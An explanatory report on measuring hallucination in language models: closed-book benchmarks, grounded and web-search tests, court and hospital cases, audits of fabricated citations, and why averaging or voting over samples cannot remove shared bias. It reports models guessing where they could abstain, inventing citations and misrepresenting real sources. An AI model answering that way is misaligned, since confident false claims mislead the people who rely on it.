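| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | at most 66% | at most 4% | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | about 7% | about 7% | 8% |

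The accuracy of LFM3-1.7B comes from Liquid AI's run on the public questions. The other accuracies and the hallucination rates are taken or derived from Artificial Analysis and Voss. The incorrect rates are calculated from these figures.

The table omits the share of given answers that are wrong, which is the ratio that matters most to a person who has just received an answer. It is 48% for LFM3-1.7B, 13% for Claude Fable 5.2, and between 2% and 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. LFM3-1.7B and Gemini 4 Carbon have similar hallucination rates, but the share of given answers that are wrong is at least about ten times as high for LFM3-1.7B.

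If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Claude Fable 5.2 is preferable to Carbon, as its net score shows. Carbon becomes preferable once a wrong answer does between 1.2 and 3.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, depending on where Carbon's accuracy lies in its possible range. Most people would put the harm from a wrong drug dose or legal citation well above that.

The denominator that AA-Omniscience uses has the advantage of making the hallucination rate depend less on how many easy questions a test contains. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 20. Its incorrect rate is 20% and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the testers delete 40 easy questions that the model answered correctly, its incorrect rate rises to 33%, but its hallucination rate stays at 50%. The disadvantage is that the hallucination rate ignores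 correct answers. If the model learned the answers to half the questions on which it abstains and made no new mistakes, its hallucination rate would rise.

### What changed between 2025 and late 2026

When Jackson and colleagues published their first results in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and all the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort had the best accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. A few days later Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached a net score of 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed its lead mainly to accuracy. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

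The original 6,000 questions remained in use until October 2026, so the change can be followed over most of a year. The 2025 figures below come from Jackson and colleagues, and the later ones from successive snapshots of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

| Model | Published | Accuracy | Incorrect rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
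| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56% | 40% | about 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | about 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | about 73% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, differ almost entirely in how often they guess. Their accuracy was about the same, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google therefore nearly halved the number of false answers without measurably adding knowledge, much as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about abstention. Gemini 4 Argon seems to continue in the same direction. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains on Artificial Analysis' overall intelligence index partly to fewer hallucinations.

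Between Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy almost doubled and the incorrect rate fell from 31% to 24%, but the hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 73%. The newer model gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about 9% of the questions, compared with about 33% for the older one. It made fewer false statements on the same questions, although the hallucination rate alone would suggest that it was less reliable. In November 2025, Anthropic held the three lowest hallucination rates on the benchmark. A year later, Google held the two lowest, and Anthropic had the highest accuracy.

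The best accuracy on the original questions rose from 39% at launch to 57% in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first, and to 67% by September. By then the best net score was 44, from GPT-6 Astra. On version 1.1, the best accuracy is 79% and the best net score is 67. The higher scores on version 1.1 are probably not due to easier questions, since Artificial Analysis found that most models score lower on the new set, but repairing faulty questions may have raised them slightly.

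The lowest hallucination rate is a poor measure of progress, because a small model that hardly ever answers can achieve it. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked MiniCPM5-1B first with a rate of 1%, while the next model had 12%. Jackson and colleagues had already noted that a model that refused every question would get a net score of zero and place fourth among the 36 models they tested. They considered this rare in practice because even the most cautious model had attempted 42% of the questions. On the public questions, LFM3-1.7B gives a definite answer only about 14% of the time, and its net score of 0.50 would have placed it fourth or better in the original ranking.

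### Reasoning effort and model size

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can choose how much effort a model spends on this. The extra effort does little to improve factual recall. Between the High and Max settings, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy rises from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67. Its incorrect rate stays at 12% or 13%, and any change in its hallucination rate is within rounding. On the older questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 at the higher of two settings and 44 at the lower. More steps may help a model connect a question to something it has stored, or notice that a candidate answer contradicts another fact, but they cannot supply a date it never learned. These comparisons are all near the top of the effort scale, so they don't show how much a model gains from reasoning compared with none at all.

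Training makes a much larger difference. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, a repost of Liquid AI's description of the model, compares it with the previous version, which had the same number of parameters. Accuracy rose from 7.33% to 8.67%, while the hallucination rate fell from 92.5% to 36.5%, so incorrect answers fell from about 86% to 33% of all questions. Liquid AI attributes the improvement to reasoning, more pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good outputs. It does not separate the effects of the three, but because accuracy hardly changed, most of the improvement must come from what the model does when it doesn't know the answer.

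Among models whose parameter counts are public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones recalled clearly more, as one would expect if storing facts takes space, but they found no such pattern for hallucination. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate of 26% was about a third of GPT-5's. Artificial Analysis noted in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters beat larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 on net score because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

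In Liquid AI's comparison table, Qwen3.5-4B answered 15.7% of the public questions correctly, while Qwen3.5-9B, which has about twice as many parameters, answered only 13.2% correctly. The smaller model probably doesn't know more. It also gave wrong answers to about 73% of the questions, compared with 41% for the larger one, and a model that attempts nearly every question will get some right by luck or from half-remembered facts. Accuracy therefore reflects both knowledge and willingness to guess, so a small difference in accuracy between a bold model and a cautious one is weak evidence of which knows more.

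Results also depend on the subject. In the 2025 tests, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. A model with a good overall rate can still do poorly in one field, and the 600 questions released with the first version were too few to measure performance in individual fields reliably.

### Errors in the grading

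Jackson and colleagues first chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its verdicts agreed with human grading better than those of three other models, including GPT-5. They do not report how often it disagreed with the human graders. Version 1.1 uses a newer grader, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Some of the errors probably start with the instructions, which are inconsistent about numbers. The 2025 instructions require a number to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer, and so count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is "100 million". But in another example, where the reference is 28, the reply "28.1 million" is marked partially correct because it gives more detail than necessary. A third example breaks the rule by accepting 1.75 metres for a man whose height is 1.73 metres. The reply "1.5" for the software version "1.5.0" is marked incorrect, although the explanation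 calls it "correct but incomplete", which sounds like the definition of a partially correct answer.

These cases are marginal, but the choice of verdict affects the rates. A slightly imprecise number marked incorrect counts as a hallucination, while the same number marked partially correct counts only in the denominator of the hallucination rate, which makes the model look more honest. The verdicts also don't record how far off an answer is. Heating values of 28.0 and 280 count as equally wrong, so the published results cannot show whether a model's numerical errors are small or large, or whether they are mostly too high or too low.

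Faulty reference answers matter more as models improve. OpenAI estimated that 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong. Nobody has published a comparable figure for AA-Omniscience, but if the rate were also 3% in version 1.1, 90 questions would have wrong reference answers. A model with perfect recall would fail those 90 and score 97% for accuracy. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because every response not marked correct would be marked incorrect.

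Under the same assumption, faulty questions could explain at most 3 of Claude Fable 5.2's 12 percentage points of wrong answers, and its hallucination rate would fall only from 57% to 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is more sensitive to errors in the test. Carbon gave wrong answers to at most about 70 of the 3,000 questions, fewer than the 90 that would be faulty under this assumption. It may have abstained on most of the faulty questions, or there may be far fewer of them than in SimpleQA. Either way, a few dozen mistakes by the question writer or the grader could make up a large part of its 4% rate, so a difference of one percentage point from that rate means little.

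Other sources of distortion seem small or are hard to measure. Developers could train on the published questions, but Artificial Analysis found that 86 models' net scores on the public and private parts of version 1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may favor models from the same family. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources are American or British. A model's published score can also change. Gemini 3 Pro's net score was 13 in November 2025 and 16 the following March, perhaps because Artificial Analysis tested a different setting or an updated version.

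Chance alone is unlikely to produce a shift of that size. Artificial Analysis runs each model through the questions only once, which Jackson and colleagues justify by running several models ten times. The standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1, or half a point on the published scale. If a model's answer to each of 6,000 questions flipped at random between right and wrong, the standard deviation would be about 0.013. A standard deviation below 0.005 means that no more than about 15% of the questions can have behaved that way.

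Grades on closed-book benchmarks are fairly steady from run to run, but the answers being graded may vary. A model asked for the same person's birthday ten times gets ten grades of "incorrect" whether it gives a different wrong date each time or repeats the same one. These benchmarks count confabulations (wrong answers that change from run to run) and stable errors together, so the error rate doesn't show which kind a model produces.

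## Error rates with documents, web search and professional work

Evaluators can give each reply on a closed-book benchmark a single grade because each reply should contain a single fact. A legal brief, a literature review or a summary of a patient's records may contain fifty facts or more. With a single grade, a brief with one wrong date could score the same as a brief in which nothing is true, so evaluators split long answers into claims and check each one against a source.

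### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

The method in its current form goes back to *FActScore* (2023). A language model first breaks an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. A checker then looks for each fact in a chosen source and marks it as supported or unsupported. ChatGPT's claim that Adam Kalai finished his dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, for example, splits into a university, which is right, and a year, which is wrong. The score for an answer *y* is:

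f(y) = supported facts in y / all facts in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y), the share of facts in a response that the source supports, over all the prompts the model responds to. This can differ a lot from the share of supported facts across all responses. Suppose the source supports 5 of the 10 facts in a short biography and 85 of the 90 facts in a long one. The two scores, 50% and 94%, average 72%, but the source supports 90% of the 100 facts.

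The average excludes refusals. The score also doesn't measure how much a model leaves out, so a model that writes only three facts, all correct, gets 100%, while one that writes 40 and gets 38 right gets 95%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the tool, lists three further assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. All three are harder to defend in medicine where, for example, a wrongly reported symptom can matter far more than a wrong appointment time, and an old guideline may contradict the one that replaced it.

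A low error rate per claim can still leave an error in most answers. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false and errors are independent. The chance that all 50 claims in an answer are true is 0.98^50, or 36%, so 64% of such answers contain at least one false claim. Reducing that 64% to 5% would require an error rate of about one per thousand claims.

Real errors are not independent, because one mistake often leads to another. A summary that mixes up two patients will get many claims wrong at once. A 2% error rate means an average of one false claim per 50-claim answer, but the share of faulty answers could be anywhere from 2%, if the model got everything wrong in those answers and nothing wrong in the rest, to 100%, if every answer had exactly one false claim. The 64% figure is an illustration, and measuring how many answers are free of errors requires counting answers as well as claims.

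### Summaries of a supplied text

The simplest grounded task is to summarise a text the user supplies. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a business's documents, runs a leaderboard for this task. Its first test used 1,000 articles, and the leading models eventually had nearly the same scores. According to Plushcap, the test that replaced it has more than 7,700 articles, some of them much longer and more complex, from fields including law, medicine and finance. A detection model called HHEM compares each summary with its article, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries it flags.

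Ant Group's finix_s1_32b ranked first on Vectara's leaderboard on 11 May 2026, with a hallucination rate of 1.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano had a rate of 3.1%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3% and DeepSeek V3 6.1%. Nano and Flash-Lite are small, cheap models, and their high rank makes sense because restating a page takes little knowledge of the world and a short, literal summary offers few opportunities for error.

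At rates this low, the detector's own mistakes matter. If HHEM wrongly flagged 1% of accurate summaries, those false alarms would make up more than half of the leading model's 1.8% hallucination rate.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), by Google researchers, combines four tests into one score. In the grounding test, models answer from a supplied document, and in the multimodal test, they answer questions about an image that also require general knowledge. The parametric test uses closed-book questions, and the search test lets models use a search tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reported that the best models at launch failed about one-third of the time. That third may include incomplete answers and abstentions as well as false statements, so it is not directly comparable with Vectara's percentages. The single score also hides differences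 between the tests, so a model that reads documents well but misreads images can score the same as one that is mediocre at everything.

### HalluHard and the effect of web search

Models with web search can answer most short factual questions correctly. GPT-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, got 95.1% of SimpleQA right with search, which is close to the maximum possible score if about 3% of the reference answers are wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason to build a harder test that looks more like professional work.

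HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. One of the medical questions is about how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 conversations in each subject other than programming, and checked five randomly chosen claims from each reply, or at most 1,500 claims per subject.

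For each claim, a judge model searches for the cited source, reads the full text and checks both the reference and the content. The reference fails if the source does not exist or is cited incorrectly. The content fails if the source does not support the claim. Either failure makes the claim a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation was correct, but the content failed because SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

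Programming replies rarely cite anything, so the judge reads each whole reply and flags any that installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The average across subjects therefore combines the share of replies flagged in programming with the share of claims flagged in the other subjects.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
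|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved the average error rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by over a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. The error rate rose slightly with search for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and for Claude on programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

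Most of the errors that remain with web search involve real sources. On research questions, search lowered the share of Claude's claims with a failed reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still had content that the source did not support. Checking only whether each cited paper existed and matched its citation would have missed more than three-quarters of the hallucinated claims. For GPT-5.2-thinking, search reduced failed references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

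Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because titles appear in many places online, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. Many papers are also available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open from the links they found. A model that can't open a paper has only the title and perhaps the abstract, so it has to guess the rest or leave it out.

These rates are approximate. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten replies, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. The two humans agreed with each other on 92.5% of content. An older automatic checker called SAFE, which reads only the snippets on a search results page, reached 81.8% agreement. The test is also stricter than a plain check for truth, because a true statement fails if the cited source does not contain it.

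The results also show that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply turned up again in later replies. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the subjects that required citations. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, because a model receives the whole conversation each time it replies. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the questions became narrower.

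Specialised legal research tools, which retrieve documents from a legal database before they answer, also hallucinate. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools. HalluHard takes most of its legal questions from that study.

A search can even replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tests 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1, on medical recommendations that official bodies later reversed. Models that gave the current recommendation from memory often switched to the old one after receiving an outdated document, even without an instruction to follow it. Adding that instruction made the effect stronger. The models followed up-to-date documents almost every time, so their weakness is in judging which documents to trust.

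An answer that repeats an obsolete guideline is faithful to its source, so it would pass a test like Vectara's. The error is also likely to be stable. If the search tool returns the same guideline each time, repeated samples will tend to agree on the same advice.

### Why a model can lead one ranking and trail in another

On the same questions in HalluHard, GPT-5.2-thinking hallucinated less than Claude Opus 4.5 on average without search, but more with search. Once a model can look things up, its memory matters less, and its choice of pages and how closely it follows them matter more. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited encyclopedic sources far more often, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. An encyclopedia article states its facts openly on the page, so a claim based on one is easier to support than a claim about an experiment described deep inside a PDF.

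Model size also has different effects on different tests. GPT-5-nano had the highest average rate of the 17 configurations on HalluHard, at 85.1%, but a later nano model from the same company did well at Vectara's summaries. Because the two are different versions, the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the difference between the tasks. HalluHard without search requires a model to recall both a source and its contents, and a small model can store few of either. Abstention also affects scores much less on HalluHard than on AA-Omniscience, because Fan and colleagues sample only claims that a model chose to make.

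The effect of more reasoning also varies. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% throughout. At higher effort, both models cited more sources and made more checkable claims, which gave them more chances to make errors.

A business choosing a model to summarise contracts should look at a summarisation test, preferably one with long legal documents, because a high rank for closed-book recall is weak evidence that a model summarises accurately.

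### Courts, a consulting firm and hospitals

Benchmarks use questions that researchers chose. Evidence from professional work shows which errors got past the people who were supposed to check the work, though it rarely gives an error rate.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, lawyers in New York cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* includes this and other cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Most involve invented citations, but the database also records false quotations and misrepresentations of real cases. Charlotin excludes mere allegations, but includes some decisions in which AI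 use remained unconfirmed.

The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal website Vaquill. It grew by about five cases a day. The total can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Some of the growth may also have come from judges and opposing lawyers getting better at spotting false citations, and Charlotin adds older cases as he finds them.

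Citations in a report by the consulting firm KPMG show that real and invented sources can be hard to tell apart. KPMG published the report, *Total Experience*, in October 2025 on how companies around the world were using AI agents. For *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, checked all 45 citations in the KPMG report. Only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 seemed to refer to a real source but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero counts altered versions of real citations as hallucinations, but its expert was cautious with this report and labelled 16 of the 28 as hallucinations and the other 12 as "unsure".

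The investigators also checked whether the 33 traceable sources supported KPMG's claims. Twelve did, seven did in part and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurately cited sources fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 whose citations had been altered. The "agents" mentioned in a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN were human employees. For a claim about AI agents at the railway company JR East, KPMG apparently cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

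According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the *Financial Times* verified the errors, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed the report's claims about them. The cause of the errors is less certain. GPTZero, which has a commercial interest in such findings, infers from the pattern of mistakes that KPMG used an AI referencing tool. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

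Hospital studies come closer to a proper error rate, because a checker can compare a summary with the patient's record. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint from August 2026 in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a summarisation tool from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, across seven hospitals. The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters and built an automatic detector that split each summary into single claims. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on all but nine of the 295 claims.

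The detector then flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in the remaining 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary. If it is wrong as often as it was in the comparison with physicians, and always in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as about 9% or as high as about 15%. That estimate is rough because the comparison covered only five summaries. Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as fabricated, but some may be slightly wrong details of real events.

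The tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes on average, so it could leave out something important without writing anything false. A hallucination rate would not count that omission. When the researchers generated a second summary, it had the same meaning as the first in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Part of that variation may come from the summaries including different facts, so it doesn't show how many of the errors were confabulations.

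In a study described by TechTarget, physicians gave feedback on 100 AI-written summaries for patients leaving hospital and noted hallucinations in 2% of them. This figure is hard to compare with the results above because the physicians recorded inaccuracies separately, in 20% of summaries, and many of those would count as hallucinations under a broader definition. They also rated whole summaries, whereas the detector examined every claim. If the errors in the seven-hospital study were spread evenly, nearly every summary there would contain at least one.

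Physicians may also overlook errors in well-written text. In a pilot on 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone Health, junior doctors edited AI drafts less than drafts by physicians, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* links this to the tendency to trust polished output. In the study TechTarget describes, however, physicians judged that 88% of the summaries had no potential for harm, so many of the errors they noticed were probably minor.

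### Newer models rarely invent references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou of Stanford repeated this test on newer models, using the original prompts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol seldom invented a citation, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and classed 22 as expired, including Walters and Wilder's.

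"Expired" means that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of the original 55% is 11%, so the finding could count as expired even if one citation in nine were still fake. The best models do much better. Turner's (2026) commentary, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, puts frontier models' rate at or near zero.

Fabricated references have become more common in published papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections and counted those to works that do not exist. Their number rose sharply after language models became widespread, to a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports on a study by researchers at Columbia University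 and elsewhere, which found that the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers has risen more than twelvefold since 2023.

Timing is part of the explanation. Yin's figure is for 2025, and KPMG's report came out that October, before the newest models that Queen and Zou tested. Court decisions come some time after the filings they concern. Even after better models appear, people also keep using older or smaller ones, some of which still invent references.

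The two kinds of study also count different things. A small rate can produce a large total when millions of people use a tool. The 146,932 invented references that Yin counted for 2025 are 0.13% of all references in the audit. The share for 2025 alone must be higher, because the audit covers other years too, but even if only a tenth of the references came from 2025, the share would be about 1.3%. Many authors wrote their references without AI, so this percentage is not the error rate of any model.

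Walters and Wilder counted citations to works that did not exist. A model can also cite a real paper for something it does not contain, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in much of HalluHard. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (September 2026) reports that even the most advanced models frequently cite the wrong medical papers. As models invent fewer titles, this kind of error could become harder to notice, because a reader who follows the link finds a real article.

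Error rates also depend on the topic. Queen and Zou classed two problems, hallucination in niche domains and the invention of software packages, as weakened, not expired. Using a separate set of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer about artworks and papers that did not exist, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. A lawyer looking for a precedent that fits an unusual argument is closer to asking about something obscure but real than someone who wants a short review of a familiar topic.

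The invented references in Yin's audit also disproportionately credit male scholars and scholars who are already prominent. This would fit the suggestion that a familiar name makes a model more likely to answer when it lacks the fact. It also means that errors that look arbitrary one at a time can be biased in the same direction overall.

If timing explains most of the gap between the tests and the published record, audits of papers written in 2027 should find fewer invented references per paper. If the rate stays high, the more likely reason is that authors are still using older models. Either way, auditors would have to read the real papers in a reference list to find out whether they support the sentences that cite them.

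## What averaging removes and what it leaves

When single answers are unreliable, aggregation combines many of them into one, usually by taking the mean, the median or a vote. It works well against errors that fall on different sides of the truth but does nothing about errors that all fall on the same side. For means, a short formula separates these two kinds of error.

### The error of a mean

Suppose a model answers the same numerical question many times. The bias, b, is the gap between the truth and the value that the average answer approaches as the number of answers grows. The variance, s², measures how widely the answers scatter around that value, and its square root, s, is the standard deviation. The correlation, r, measures how strongly two answers tend to deviate from that value in the same direction. It is 0 if one deviation gives no information about another and 1 if the deviations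 are always identical.

Each answer's error is a shared bias, b, plus a deviation that is zero on average. Averaging n answers leaves b unchanged, because every answer contains it. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore b² plus the variance of the average deviation.

To find that variance, add up the n deviations, square the sum and divide by n². The square contains n products of a deviation with itself, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different deviations, each worth rs². Dividing the total by n² gives s²[r + (1 − r)/n], so:

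expected squared error of the mean = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Averaging more answers shrinks only the part divided by n. The rest, b² + rs², is the shared error, and no number of answers reduces it. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* shows that combining N unbiased classifiers divides the variance by N if their errors are independent, but leaves it unchanged if the correlation is 1. A more general formula, which *DICE* (2021) credits to Ueda and Nakano, allows each member to have its own bias. The first term, b², then becomes the square of the average bias, so biases in opposite directions can cancel.

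The scatter left in the mean is the same as if someone had averaged a smaller number of independent answers:

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.6, ten answers count as about 1.6 independent answers, and a hundred count as about 1.7. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 1.67. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for people in the same household giving similar answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies it to repeated samples from language models. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose individual biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces those biases only about as much as using 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel stays almost as biased as one evaluator, while the random noise in the scores falls to 29% of one evaluator's.

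The effective number of answers accounts only for scatter. A hundred uncorrelated answers have an effective number of 100 even if they all come from a model that overestimates by 120 on average.

Repeated answers to the same question are almost uncorrelated. Bay and Yearick analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. For a given problem, the correlation between attempts was about 0.0007. Across the whole set of problems it was about 0.4, and in records from larger Llama models it was between 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation is higher across the whole set because the problems differ in difficulty, and two attempts at a hard problem are both likely to fail.

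Those correlations concern whether answers are right or wrong, but the same reasoning applies to the size of numerical errors. For one fixed question, r is close to zero and the shared error is all bias. Across many questions, the bias varies, but two answers to the same question share it, so their errors are correlated. Both descriptions refer to the same error, so an analyst who enters it in the formula as both b and r counts it twice.

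### A precise interval around the wrong number

Suppose the true value is 400, and a model's samples average 520 with a standard deviation of 150. The bias is 120. The expected squared error of a single sample is 120² + 150² = 36,900, so the root-mean-square error (its square root) is about 192. For the mean of a hundred independent samples, the expected squared error is 120² + 150²/100 = 14,625, and the root-mean-square error is about 121. Averaging a hundred samples therefore reduces the error by 37%, and averaging more could reduce it by only about one more unit, to the bias of 120.

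People who average samples often report a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples, so for a hundred samples it is 15. The interval is then 520 ± 29.4, or roughly 491 to 549, and the true value is far outside it. The table shows how the interval changes with the number of samples, assuming a known standard deviation and normally distributed errors.

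| Samples averaged | Root-mean-square error | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 226 to 814 | 87% |
| 10 | 129 | 427 to 613 | 28% |
| 25 | 124 | 461 to 579 | 2% |
| 100 | 121 | 491 to 549 | less than one in a billion |

The interval is calculated correctly. It contains 520 in 95% of repetitions because the samples estimate the model's average answer, which is 520. That average equals the true value only if the bias is zero. The bias can't be detected from the samples, because they would look the same if the true value were 520.

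Researchers who use language models to imitate survey respondents have studied this problem closely. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) shows that if the generated answers are biased, the probability that the confidence interval misses the truth approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) calls the result "false precision". In its example, 40% of real students can answer a test question, but 60% of the model's simulated students get it right. With about 18 or more simulated students, the interval is too narrow to include the real 40%.

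Their remedy is to limit the number of simulated answers. They take similar questions for which they have real people's results, compute intervals from the model's answers, and increase the number of answers until the intervals miss too many of the real results. The largest number reached before that point becomes the limit for the new question. A model that imitates people badly gets a low limit and so a wide interval. The method works only if the new question resembles the old ones, and it needs data from real people because the gap between them and the model can't be measured from simulated answers alone.

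A model can also be asked to state an interval, for example "between 300 and 500, with 95% confidence". Unlike an interval computed from repeated samples, a stated interval could in principle account for missing knowledge as well as scatter. In practice it is usually too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested such intervals on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people have looked up. The intervals contained the true value less often than the stated confidence levels implied, and asking for a higher confidence level often barely increased how often they contained it.

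### Votes and Condorcet's theorem

Voting, which takes the most common of many sampled answers, can also be biased. Suppose 30% of a model's samples give the right answer, 35% give the same wrong answer, and the other 35% scatter over many different wrong answers. A single sample is right 30% of the time, a vote among 100 samples about 25% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 about 2%. As the number of samples grows, the vote's chance of being right approaches zero, because voting finds the model's most common answer and here that answer is false.

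How quickly this happens depends on the lead of the most common answer over the next. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that in a vote among K independent answers, the chance that the most common answer fails to win is at most (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2), where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the lead. With ten possible answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, about 260 sampled answers are enough to keep that chance to 5%. With a lead of 5 points, the bound requires about 4,150. The bound is cautious, since in the example above the false answer wins about 97% of votes with 1,000 samples each.

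The 35% of answers that are scattered don't affect which answer eventually wins. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides answers into the same three groups and proves that the long-run result depends only on the balance between the right answer and the leading wrong one. Of the samples that give one of those two answers, 54% (35 in 65) are wrong. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches zero if this share is above 50% and 100% if it is below. More scatter only makes accuracy approach its limit more slowly.

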